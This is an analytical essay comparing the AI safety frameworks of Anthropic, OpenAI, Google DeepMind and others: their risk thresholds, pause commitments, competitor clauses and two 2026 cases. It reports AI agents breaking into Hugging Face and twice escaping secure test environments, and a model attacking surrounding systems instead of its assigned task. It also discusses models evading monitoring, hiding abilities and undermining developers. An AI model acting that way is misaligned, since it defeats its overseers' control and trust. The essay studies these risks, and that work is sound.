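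A company's definition of catastrophe mostly determines which of its documents covers a danger, so different definitions don't show that the companies care about different numbers of deaths. OpenAI uses both of its definitions at once, for different purposes, and says it set the higher bar so that the worst risks get the attention they deserve. Both OpenAI and Anthropic deal with lesser harms through other policies. But when a danger falls below one company's bar and that company therefore sets no threshold for it, as seems to have happened with cyberattack, the difference in definitions becomes a disagreement about what to do.

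### Chemical and biological weapons

The companies' thresholds are most alike for known weapons. A model crosses Anthropic's lower threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, a chemical or biological weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it gives a "novice", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, enough help to create a known biological or chemical threat.

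The wording could still matter. A model might help a chemistry graduate make a nerve agent but not help spread it through a crowd. That model would reach OpenAI's threshold, because the graduate could now create a known threat, but it might not cross Anthropic's, which also requires help with using the weapon. This is probably just a difference in drafting. OpenAI evidently cares about use as well, since its tests for biological weapons cover five stages, from having the idea to releasing the agent.

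Google DeepMind puts more weight on the harm. A model reaches the company's main threshold if, in a set of reference scenarios, it helps people with low to medium resources enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. If a model raised the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 100,000 people from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, expected deaths would rise by 100 a year. The model seems to reach the threshold if "severe" describes the attack, but 100 deaths may be too few if it describes the rise in expected deaths. The framework does not settle which reading is right. In April 2026, Google DeepMind added a lower threshold, which covers a material risk of attacks that would do significant but not severe harm.

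#### Compared with what?

To measure how much a model helps an attacker, a developer must decide what the attacker could have done without it. OpenAI compares the model with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind compares it with a world that has no generative AI. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons compares it with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, but Anthropic states no baseline for known weapons.

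Comparing every model with a fixed past baseline helps a company notice a gradual rise in risk that it may miss if it compares each model only with the last. Suppose a novice has a 5% chance of completing a difficult laboratory step with the tools of 2021, and each year's new model adds three percentage points. No model looks dangerous compared with the previous year's, but after five years the novice's chance is 20%, four times what it was in 2021.

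All three companies have chosen baselines that avoid this problem, so they agree on the important point. The choice between a 2021 and a 2023 baseline matters only to the extent that the models of 2023 helped attackers, and they probably did not help much with designing new weapons.

In the 2025 version of its framework, Meta instead asked whether a model would uniquely enable somebody to carry out a catastrophic attack. On a natural reading, this threshold becomes harder to cross as other tools improve. If a rival had already released an equally capable model, Meta's model would not uniquely enable the attack. This is closer to a real disagreement, because the last company to reach a dangerous ability could cross a fixed threshold without crossing Meta's.

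xAI set a limit of another kind in its 2025 framework. Its deployed system had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted questions in its tests. A limit like this measures what gets past the safeguards rather than what the model knows, so an expert model and an ignorant one could both pass.

#### New weapons

The thresholds for more advanced weapons differ in substance. Anthropic's concerns a well-funded team, such as one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. Without AI, such a team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists to develop a new weapon. A model crosses the threshold if it can replace that specialist. Anthropic describes scarce expertise as the main barrier to such weapons at present, and it revised the threshold in May 2026 to better match the threat it worries about.

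A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, which is fairly close to Anthropic's test. It also reaches the threshold if, once connected to the right tools and equipment, it can carry out the whole process of making a regulated or new biological threat with no human involved.

A model that could run an automated laboratory and produce a known, regulated virus from start to finish would be rated Critical at OpenAI. It would not cross Anthropic's higher threshold, because the virus is not new, though it would probably cross the lower one. Anthropic seems to think that attackers mainly lack rare knowledge, while OpenAI also worries about attackers no longer needing laboratory skills. Biologists could in principle find out whether a lack of knowledge or a lack of skill does more to prevent attacks, so the disagreement is more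 about facts than values.

With nuclear weapons, the uncertainty is about how to study the danger. In April 2025, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons from its tracked categories to its "research categories", which cover dangers it studies without setting thresholds. It argued that the crucial information is classified, that fissile material is hard to get, and that nobody can study the subject fully outside a classified setting. It did not argue that nuclear weapons are less harmful, and it still trains its models to refuse requests for help with them.

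### Cyberattack

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it removes the bottlenecks that limit how many cyberattacks people can carry out. It could do this by automating a complete attack on a reasonably well-defended target, or by automating the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice. OpenAI placed Astra at Critical, the level above High. Google DeepMind has one threshold, which depends on the expected harm from high-impact attacks.

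Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz found it odd that the company left them out of its core threat models. He understood the argument that cyberattacks are not catastrophic enough on their own, but thought that in practice Anthropic needs to deal with them.

That argument follows from Anthropic's definition of a catastrophe. A wave of attacks that cost $300 billion would be a severe harm under the Preparedness Framework even if nobody died, but it might not come close to destabilising the world. Anthropic and OpenAI could therefore make identical forecasts about hacking and still disagree about whether to include it in their lists of dangers. No experiment would settle that disagreement, because it depends on how severe a company thinks a harm must be before this kind of policy should cover it.

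OpenAI has a second reason for tracking hacking, which doesn't depend on the size of the damage. A model that can break into well-defended systems might also break out of the restricted environment where a company tests it, or get around the software that monitors it. The company could then become unable to notice and reduce every other risk. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August 2026, named two recent signs of growing risk. One was an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills, and the other was the early evidence about Astra.

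Anthropic's threshold for sabotage by AI systems covers part of this danger. It would apply if a model used its hacking skill to disable Anthropic's own monitoring, but no threshold in the policy would apply if a criminal used the same model to attack a power grid. So the two companies' rules overlap more on models acting by themselves than on people misusing them.

Google DeepMind tracks the danger of cyberattacks, but it recommends securing models that are good at them against theft by insiders and well-resourced criminals, rather than by the most capable states. It argues that automated defences and society's ability to adapt make stronger, more costly security unnecessary. This is a forecast about whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI, and events may prove it right or wrong.

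### Manipulation

OpenAI listed persuasion among the dangers it tracked in its first framework, in December 2023, and removed it from the list in April 2025. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025, so the two companies appear to have moved in opposite directions within six months.

OpenAI explained that persuasion did not fit its criteria for tracking. An ability must be measurable and offer a plausible path to severe harm. The harm must be one that people could not already cause with existing tools, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI thought that many of the problems with AI persuasion needed society-wide solutions. It pointed to its ban on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, its investigations of influence operations, and its work on technical standards and laws for showing where media came from.

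A model reaches Google DeepMind's threshold if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and if severe harm could reasonably follow. The company calls the threshold exploratory and says it may change a great deal.

Suppose a campaign uses a model to hold long, friendly conversations with two million voters, and enough of them change their minds to decide an election. The model has clearly changed beliefs and behaviour in a high-stakes situation, but it is very hard to measure the harm in deaths or dollars, or to name the moment it happened. A developer who thinks a safety framework needs measurable thresholds will leave this danger to other policies, while one who thinks a vague threshold is better than none will include it.

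In May 2026, OpenAI listed harmful manipulation among the four risks in its Frontier Governance Framework. The European Union's code of practice lists the same four, so the law is enough to explain why OpenAI included manipulation. OpenAI set no tiers for manipulation, called its approach exploratory, and repeated that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. Google DeepMind may also have had the code in mind, since it added its manipulation threshold two months after the code appeared.

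Google DeepMind and OpenAI thus disagree less about manipulation than they appear to from their tables of contents. Both think the science is immature. Google DeepMind adds that manipulation causes harm relatively slowly and that society can defend itself, which resembles OpenAI's reasons for handling it elsewhere. They mainly disagree about whether to write down a threshold before anyone can measure manipulation well.

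### AI systems that work against their developers

All three companies also consider whether an AI system might undermine the people in charge of it, but they define the danger differently. Anthropic's threshold requires that people rely heavily on the system and give it extensive access to sensitive assets, and that the system be moderately capable of acting on its own and of subterfuge. Google DeepMind's threshold depends only on the model's abilities. A model reaches it if it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that the company cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control.

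Suppose two companies run identical copies of a stealthy model. One lets it write the code that trains its successors, and the other lets it answer questions about lost parcels. Both copies meet Google DeepMind's threshold, but probably only the first meets Anthropic's. Anthropic takes a model's use into account because it thinks the danger is greatest inside AI companies, where a system could tamper with its successors or with the evidence about their safety.

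OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets no threshold for loss of control. It treats a model's ability to evade safeguards, hide its abilities in tests or survive on its own as research categories, because OpenAI considers most of these threats too poorly understood to track. OpenAI's legal document has three tiers for loss of control, but it describes them as exploratory except where they concern AI self-improvement.

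### Automated AI research

The last danger is a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up AI research, and the better systems it produces speed it up further. New dangers could then appear faster than anyone could prepare for them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all give roughly this reason for having a threshold, so their different definitions are attempts to identify when the same process becomes dangerous.

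Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each have one test based on whether AI could do the work of researchers. Anthropic asks whether its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. Google DeepMind asks whether a model can automate the work of "any team" at Google that is improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. OpenAI's Critical level includes a "superhuman research-scientist agent", with no cost condition.

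Models that could replace everyone at three times the cost of the humans would meet Anthropic's test but probably not Google DeepMind's. It is also unclear whether "any team" in Google DeepMind's test means every team or at least one. If it means at least one, a model that could replace only the easiest team to automate would meet that test long before it met Anthropic's. These details look like accidents of drafting. Probably no one at either company firmly believes that the danger begins at one times the cost of the humans, or at five.

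#### A threefold speed-up

The other tests concern the speed of progress. Anthropic's requires progress at double the earlier rate, and the company explains "double" with an example. Suppose that in a normal year a developer triples both the computing power it uses and the efficiency of its algorithms, for a 3 × 3 = 9-fold scale-up. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so a developer that fits two years' progress into one achieves an 81-fold scale-up, not an 18-fold one. If progress is *s* times as fast as normal, the scale-up in a year is 9 to the power *s*.

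OpenAI's Critical level requires a model to cause a "generational" improvement, such as the one from its o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies about 20 weeks in 2024. The faster pace must also be sustainable for several months. Google DeepMind's level requires only that AI has been used to speed up AI development so that progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

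The next table applies all three tests, assuming that the companies measure speed from the same baseline and that any speed-up is due to AI.

| Speed of progress | Scale-up in a year | Time for a 20-week generation | Anthropic's test | OpenAI's Critical test | Google DeepMind's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 9-fold | 20 weeks | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| 1.5 times | 27-fold | 13.3 weeks | Not met | Not met | Unclear |
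| 2 times | 81-fold | 10 weeks | Met | Not met | Probably met |
| 3 times | 729-fold | 6.7 weeks | Met | Not met | Probably met |
| 5 times | 59,049-fold | 4 weeks | Met | Met, if sustainable for several months | Met |

A company whose rate of progress had tripled would be well past Anthropic's threshold but still short of OpenAI's. Anthropic also requires that the trend seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

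OpenAI and Anthropic use different baselines. OpenAI's is the rate of progress in 2024. Anthropic requires progress to be double both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it saw over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to the research. But the difference in baselines can't explain the whole gap between the thresholds. If progress in 2024 was 20% slower than the higher of Anthropic's two rates, a fivefold speed-up on 2024 would be fourfold by Anthropic's measure, and if it was 20% faster, sixfold. In either case, OpenAI's Critical level is much harder to reach than a doubling.

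#### Speeding up progress and speeding up researchers

OpenAI also has a lower threshold. A model reaches High if it has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what they had in 2024. This threshold measures help to researchers, whereas Anthropic's measures progress. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy left unclear which of the two its test measured, and Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that doubling researchers' productivity was not enough to meet it.

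The difference is large, because researchers' work is only one contribution to progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much faster researchers would have to work to double the overall rate. In Anthropic's illustrative figures, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each grow threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, which is an 81-fold gain. If computing power still grows threefold, algorithms must become 81 ÷ 3 = 27 times as efficient. That is three normal years' improvement (3 × 3 × 3), so progress on algorithms must be three times as fast.

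Researchers also need computing power to run experiments. If computing power matters as much as labour and its supply grows no faster than before, then on a simple economic model the speed of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour. A company would therefore need nine times the labour to triple that speed. Cotra's own range was four to nine times the labour at first, and perhaps ten times after several months, as the easiest ideas run out.

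The same model gives a rough idea of where OpenAI's High threshold falls. If an assistant is worth as much as a researcher, giving one to every researcher doubles the labour. Algorithmic progress then runs at √2, or about 1.4, times its normal speed. Computing power still grows at its normal rate, so overall progress is about 1.2 times as fast as normal. On these assumptions, OpenAI's two thresholds are at about 1.2 and 5 times the normal speed, and Anthropic's single threshold is between them at 2. OpenAI starts to respond earlier but saves its strictest response until later, so it makes little sense to call either company's definition stricter without comparing what they do at each point.

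Anthropic's and OpenAI's definitions could give opposite results when AI offsets a slowdown in progress. Suppose a chip shortage would have halved the rate of progress, but AI assistance doubled it again. Progress would look normal, although AI was doing an enormous amount of the work. In July 2026, Anthropic specified that this would not cross its threshold, reasoning that if AI merely offsets a slowdown, the trend could well continue without runaway acceleration. OpenAI's High threshold could be crossed many times over, since its researchers would be getting far more help than in 2024.

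#### Applying the definitions to one company

In November 2026, METR published figures on the acceleration in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's main estimate as about double the rate from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic then announced that it had met its threshold, though Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that the company relied on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed.

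METR's entire range is below the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's Critical test. METR's baseline is not calendar 2024, but it would have to be very different from 2024 to close that gap. OpenAI could therefore conclude from similar evidence that it had not reached its highest threshold, unless it judged that it had a superhuman research agent.

Even people who apply the same definition have trouble agreeing. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded from it that Anthropic had crossed the threshold before announcing it. METR reported that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders cannot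 easily choose between these interpretations because Anthropic withheld most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

Anthropic has repeatedly changed its own threshold for AI research. It added the threshold in October 2024 and split it in two in March 2025, one for automating the work of a junior researcher and one for a dramatic acceleration. In February 2026 it adopted a test based on fitting two years of progress into one, which it clarified in April and revised in July, admitting that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". These versions differ from one another about as much as Anthropic's current version differs from OpenAI's. So Anthropic is probably not defending a fixed position against its rivals, and much of the gap between a doubling and a fivefold speed-up may exist because nobody has yet seen where the danger begins.

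## What developers commit to do when a threshold is reached

A threshold matters only if crossing it changes what a company does. Two developers could set the same threshold and still disagree about what to do after crossing it, with one stopping work and the other publishing a report.

The table compares two demanding thresholds, the Critical level in OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework and the threshold for automated AI research in version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

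| | OpenAI, Critical | Anthropic, automated research |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Good enough to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, during development as well as before release | A list of projects on security, monitoring and alignment, with no set level of safety |
| Stopping work | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard | Delay as needed, but only in two scenarios that depend on competitors |
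| Who decides | The company's leaders, advised by an internal safety group; the board can reverse them | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; in some cases the board and a separate trust must also approve |
| Outside checks | Tests by third parties where OpenAI thinks them warranted | A published review by at least one independent expert party |

OpenAI commits to achieving a result, though it judges for itself whether it has done so, while Anthropic mostly commits to carrying out particular tasks. Anthropic plans to fund ambitious security research, keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for threats, and test its models' behaviour systematically. It also wants its own testers to become better at finding ways around its safeguards than the outsiders it pays to do the same.

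Anthropic recommends much more for the industry as a whole. It thinks a developer at this threshold should make a strong argument that nobody could use its models to make a catastrophe significantly more likely. The argument should cover even teams backed by powerful states and the developer's own chief executive.

The gap between what Anthropic plans and what it recommends is smaller for less capable models. For known chemical and biological weapons, it promises to keep protections at least as strong as its current ones, which it expects to meet its recommendation. For new weapons, it promises to extend those protections to more uses of the model, but it recommends that even well-funded attackers should be unlikely to succeed. That would probably require security good enough to stop hostile states from stealing a model's weights.

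Suppose each company had a model past the threshold in the table, and tests showed that a skilled criminal group could still bypass the safeguards and do enormous damage. OpenAI could not release its model without breaking its own rule. Unless one of the competitor scenarios applied, Anthropic could release its model if it disclosed the danger in a Risk Report and explained why it thought the benefits justified the release.

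### Who decides and who checks

At Anthropic, staff with the relevant expertise assess the risks and draft the Risk Report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release goes ahead. They report their decisions to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body. They also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the Trust.

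The board and the Trust must approve a report themselves if the decision to proceed depends heavily on marginal risk, the risk a model adds when rivals' models already exist. An extra check is sensible here because a company can easily excuse its own decisions by arguing that "somebody else would do it anyway". Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to demand an outside review and veto the choice of reviewer.

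These bodies have limited independence from the people they oversee. Tsai (2026), in *Anthropic S-1*, quotes a news report that the Trust will appoint most of the board after Anthropic goes public, but that the seven co-founders will keep 50.1% of shareholder votes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as allowing the founders to overrule the Trust with employees' support.

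OpenAI follows the same basic order, in which the leaders decide and the board can then step in. In research on people, by contrast, a committee must approve a study before it begins.

Anthropic's outside reviewers must have experience with the ways safety tests can mislead, and neither they nor their organisation may have a financial interest in the company. They see nearly everything, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They must protect confidential information but may otherwise criticise the company freely.

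Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review of a Risk Report only when the report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version omits so much that an outsider could not tell whether to agree with it. A model is "highly capable" if Anthropic has concluded that it crosses the threshold for automated research. Anthropic's own officers, board and Trust judge whether the public version omits that much. About once a year, a different outside party checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

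Anthropic has invited some outside scrutiny before it had to. METR reviewed part of the August 2026 Risk Report with access to the unredacted text, and also tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before release. It did the testing under an unpaid agreement that let Anthropic review and edit the summary before METR approved it (METR, 2026). This is better than no outside check, but it gives Anthropic more influence over the wording than the company's own rules for a full review would.

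### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic's original 2023 policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels and included a commitment to pause. It was much closer to a promise about results. According to GovAI, Anthropic called it a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its measures kept the risks "below acceptable levels".

Anthropic defined the first few levels in detail and left the later ones mostly blank, hoping to fill them in once it knew more. It met the third level in May 2025. The fourth and fifth would have been far harder to meet. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, an American research organisation, which found that security against the most capable attackers is "currently not possible" and will probably require government help.

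In version 3.0, published on February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the promise with its own plans, its recommendations for the industry, and a few commitments that apply only when competitors are in a particular position.

Anthropic gave several reasons. It had hoped that a model would clearly cross a threshold and that it could use this to persuade governments and rivals to act. Instead, nobody could say whether its models had crossed one, which weakened the public case for action. Governments had also become more interested in competitiveness and growth than in safety. Anthropic could have defined the fourth and fifth levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

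#### The collective-action argument

Anthropic's main reason was its fear that if a careful developer paused alone, careless ones would set the pace. It added that the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research, so pausing alone could leave the world less safe.

Whether this is right depends on how much good the careful company does by continuing development. To use invented numbers, suppose four developers each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, for a total of about 4%. If the careful one pauses, the total falls to about 3%, unless the other three become more dangerous as a result. Each would have to become a third more dangerous to cancel the benefit. That might happen if they depend on the careful company's research, or if its customers move to the least careful rival, but it is a large effect to assume.

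The calculation leaves out how a pause would affect everyone else's beliefs. GovAI's Williams and Freund point out that a pause would have credibly signaled that Anthropic thought the danger was serious, and might have prompted governments to solve the collective-action problem. A Risk Report that describes an unacceptable danger and then defends going ahead will not get the same reaction.

Any developer can also use this argument. A company usually thinks it is more responsible than its rivals, so each can conclude that the world needs it to stay at the frontier. If they all reason this way, none will pause, even if they would all prefer a general pause. Anthropic acknowledges the problem and concludes that third parties should ideally decide which developers' safety arguments are good enough. GovAI accepts that the collective-action problem is real, but thinks that if Anthropic believes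 this, it should be pushing harder for regulation.

#### Was it a broken promise?

The best defence against Zvi Mowshowitz's charge that Anthropic broke its promise is that the promise always had an exception. Under the 2023 version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless actor was close to causing a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. In October 2024, it widened the exception to cover cases where any other developer was about to cross one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. If it used this exception, Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall danger and lobby the US government to act.

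When Anthropic dropped the promise, it already had an exception for roughly the situation it was worried about. This makes the change smaller than it looked, but it doesn't fully answer the charge. The exception was in a footnote, so readers who missed it were misled, and GovAI notes that Anthropic let people believe the commitment was firmer than it was. Even readers who found the footnote could reasonably have expected Anthropic to start from strict safeguards and justify any weakening of them. Under version 3.0, the company instead starts from its existing safeguards and adds stricter ones if rivals do or if it has a clear lead.

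Anthropic changed the old rule before reaching the levels where it would have become very burdensome, and did not release a model in violation of it. Changing the rule instead of breaking it is an important difference for the company's honesty, though a small one for someone who had counted on Anthropic to stop. GovAI concludes that openly dropping a commitment is better than keeping one that nobody will follow.

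The episode also suggests caution in inferring consensus from similar frameworks. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI both had policies promising to halt if their safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic retreated from that promise after looking closely at what it would have to give up by halting. GovAI worries that other companies will now use this as an excuse to do the same.

### Clauses about competitors

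Like Anthropic, other developers made their safeguards depend on their competitors. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examined the thirteen safety frameworks that existed in October 2025 and found that at least six referred, explicitly or implicitly, to the risk a model adds to that already posed by competitors' models. The next table shows what each of the six companies could do if a rival had released an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards. Anthropic's row uses its current policy instead of the one the paper examined.

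| Company and version | If a rival's equally dangerous model has weaker safeguards |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | It may lower its own safeguards, under several conditions |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | It may lower the security it recommends for the model's weights, if the rival's model is publicly available |
| Meta, February 2025 | It may find that its model is not over the critical threshold at all, because an attacker could manage without it |
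| Microsoft, February 2025 | It considers how much help the model adds to existing tools, including models anyone can download |
| Amazon, February 2025 | It looks for help beyond public research and existing tools, which might include rivals' models |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | It keeps to its own plans but need not meet its stricter recommendations |

OpenAI sets the most detailed conditions for lowering its safeguards in response to a rival. It must rigorously confirm that the rival's model has reached the threshold without comparable safeguards, and judge that lowering its own would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, stay more protective than the rival, and share information to show that it is doing so. Google DeepMind justifies its clause more generally, on the grounds that some safeguards do society little good unless every relevant developer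 adopts them.

#### Can a company use such a clause safely?

The idea behind these clauses is reasonable, because if a terrorist can already get the same help elsewhere, a company that spends a lot of money locking down its own model makes almost no difference. Williams and colleagues accept that measuring added risk is often sensible but doubt that a company can establish what it needs to know about a competitor.

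The company first has to find out whether the rival's model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic could not determine this even for its own Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, so it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. The company then has to find out how good the rival's safeguards are, although the rival may keep some of them secret for good security reasons. A mistake at either step can lead the company to relax its own safeguards when it shouldn't.

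Even with perfect information, total risk stays level only if the terrorist knows about the weaker model and can easily switch to it, and if combining the two models is no more useful than using either alone. The logic mostly fails for dangers that come from the AI system itself. If one badly controlled model has a 1% chance of escaping its developer's control, adding a second with its own 1% chance nearly doubles the risk that at least one escapes.

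Small increases in risk also compound. Suppose six companies, one after another, each raise the total risk by 10% because they don't consider that a meaningful increase. The total risk is then about 1.77 times what it was, although no company has made an increase it considers meaningful. Williams and colleagues add that an aircraft manufacturer could hardly persuade a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor's planes had killed more people.

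#### Is a shared clause an agreement in rules?

The six companies agree on the general idea that a developer's duties depend partly on what other developers do, but they turn it into quite different rules. OpenAI allows an exception to its safeguards but must announce when it uses it. Meta built the comparison with other developers into the threshold itself, so it could reach the same result without an exception or an announcement. Microsoft and Amazon may not have been thinking mainly about competitors. In the terms used for bioethics, these rules are different specifications of one principle.

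Anthropic's current commitments work in the opposite direction from OpenAI's clause, because they raise its obligations when rivals behave well. There are three:

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match their overall level of protection, and delay until it does.
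- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

If OpenAI, Anthropic and a careless third company are all at the frontier, OpenAI's clause means it may lower its safeguards towards the third company's, though it must stay above them. Anthropic has no duty to match OpenAI, because its commitment applies only when *all* the relevant competitors are careful. If the third company becomes careful too, OpenAI loses its exception and Anthropic has to match the others. The two rules therefore lead to similar conduct in both situations, and one careless company can relax the obligations of the other two.

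So the clauses contain some agreement, but mostly about when a company is excused from its commitments. Such agreement can equally support high or low standards, depending on how the least careful developer behaves.

Rawls's test for a *modus vivendi* was whether the parties would keep to an arrangement once they were strong enough to do without it. Anthropic's first commitment passes as written, because the company promises restraint when it is far ahead. OpenAI's also passes, because the company can't use its exception until a rival has a model at the same level. But Anthropic's promise lapses as soon as it no longer believes it has a significant lead, and in a close race it may never have clear evidence of one. Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations, which is somewhat reassuring but doesn't commit it to pausing.

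### OpenAI and the Critical threshold

In two recent cases, we can compare what companies wrote with what they did. When OpenAI's model Astra approached the Critical level in cybersecurity, the Preparedness Framework called for safeguards during development and a halt until OpenAI had worked out what those safeguards should be. OpenAI's agents had also just broken into Hugging Face during a test, which gave the company a second reason to slow down.

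| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the July break-in | Paused some training of its latest models for two weeks |
| August 7 | Announced that it could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level |
| August 18 | Disclosed the pause and kept its largest planned training run on hold |
| August 28 | Restarted a large run after putting new security requirements in place |
| September 1 | Rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
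| September 3 | Released Astra |
| September 20 to October 1 | Paused some work again |

The training was reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. OpenAI was most worried about runs where a model could execute code or reach the internet.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced the August 7 finding the day after the company reached it. OpenAI acted before it was certain, putting work involving Astra under its strictest security requirements and extending monitoring to every use of the model with tools. Some training and testing continued in environments that met the new standard, while much of the rest stayed paused.

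Whether this satisfied the rule depends on how one reads "halt". A defender could say that OpenAI specified its safeguards in August and held the riskiest work until they were in place. A critic could reply that OpenAI formally rated the model Critical four days after restarting the large run, so the strictest form of the rule never applied. OpenAI controlled both the rating and the timing, and an outsider cannot tell whether the order of the restart and the rating mattered.

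OpenAI said the delay came at great cost and slowed its research, and it estimated that monitoring used extra computing power equal to roughly 20% of the work it monitored. It could have tried to use its competitor clause as an excuse, but its announcements about Astra did not. The delay is better evidence of agreement in conduct than anything in a published framework, because OpenAI gave up something valuable to follow a version of its own rule. It is uncertain how much the rule influenced that decision, since the first pause followed an embarrassing break-in at another company and OpenAI might have stopped without any framework.

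It is harder to judge whether the safeguards were good enough. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. About one attempt in twelve therefore got past Astra's own refusals, though other filters might have caught it. In another test, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned task 56% of the time, while Astra never did. These are large improvements, but the framework sets no pass mark for them, so a company could say it had sufficiently minimised the risk whether it required a refusal rate of 90% or 99%.

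Events soon cast doubt on part of OpenAI's judgment. On September 26, Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that agents had again got out of a secure test environment the weekend before, and that the upgrades OpenAI made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient. OpenAI, which had resumed the large run about three weeks earlier, paused training again. In October it stopped letting frontier models use the internet at all during training, according to Campbell (2026) in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. The failure shows that a company can follow its procedure, bear the expense, and still be wrong about whether its protections will hold. Because it concerned the security of OpenAI's research systems, it does not show that the safeguards on the released model were inadequate.

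Anthropic responded differently to similar news. On September 1, the day OpenAI rated Astra Critical, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". The card attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic still released the models. This was consistent with its policy for misaligned systems, which is to report on their abilities, its monitoring and the level of risk. The two companies were in different positions, because the agents that had broken into Hugging Face were OpenAI's.

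### Anthropic and the automated-research threshold

Anthropic crossed a threshold of its own in November 2026 and told investors in a securities filing. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, which required it to describe the risks of its business. Zinner traced how that description changed. On October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards. On November 2, it admitted that this had already happened and added that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 10, stated that the company had met the threshold.

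The day before, Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.2 and stated in the system card that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Based on its September tests, METR had thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

The two statements are compatible because the card is about one model, while the filing is about the progress Anthropic expects from future models. Anthropic's policy counts expected progress as well as observed progress. This is reasonable because measurements of progress arrive after the research that produced it, so a company that waited for proof would apply its safeguards late. But outsiders have to take the forecast on trust. Zinner notes that Anthropic did not identify the future models in the filing or say how much acceleration it expected from them. METR listed forecasts for future models among the things redactions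 kept it from sharing.

The judgment had been close for months. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic put the acceleration below the threshold of a factor of two. METR calculated that the figures in the private version implied a factor of 1.97, and thought the public version understated the speed-up. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards the view that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by mid-July, but the estimate was so close to the limit that reasonable people could easily disagree.

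Meeting the threshold committed Anthropic to the projects on security, monitoring and alignment, and to reporting on them with outside review. It did not by itself commit the company to stop anything. In the filing, Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications" and promised further reports. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

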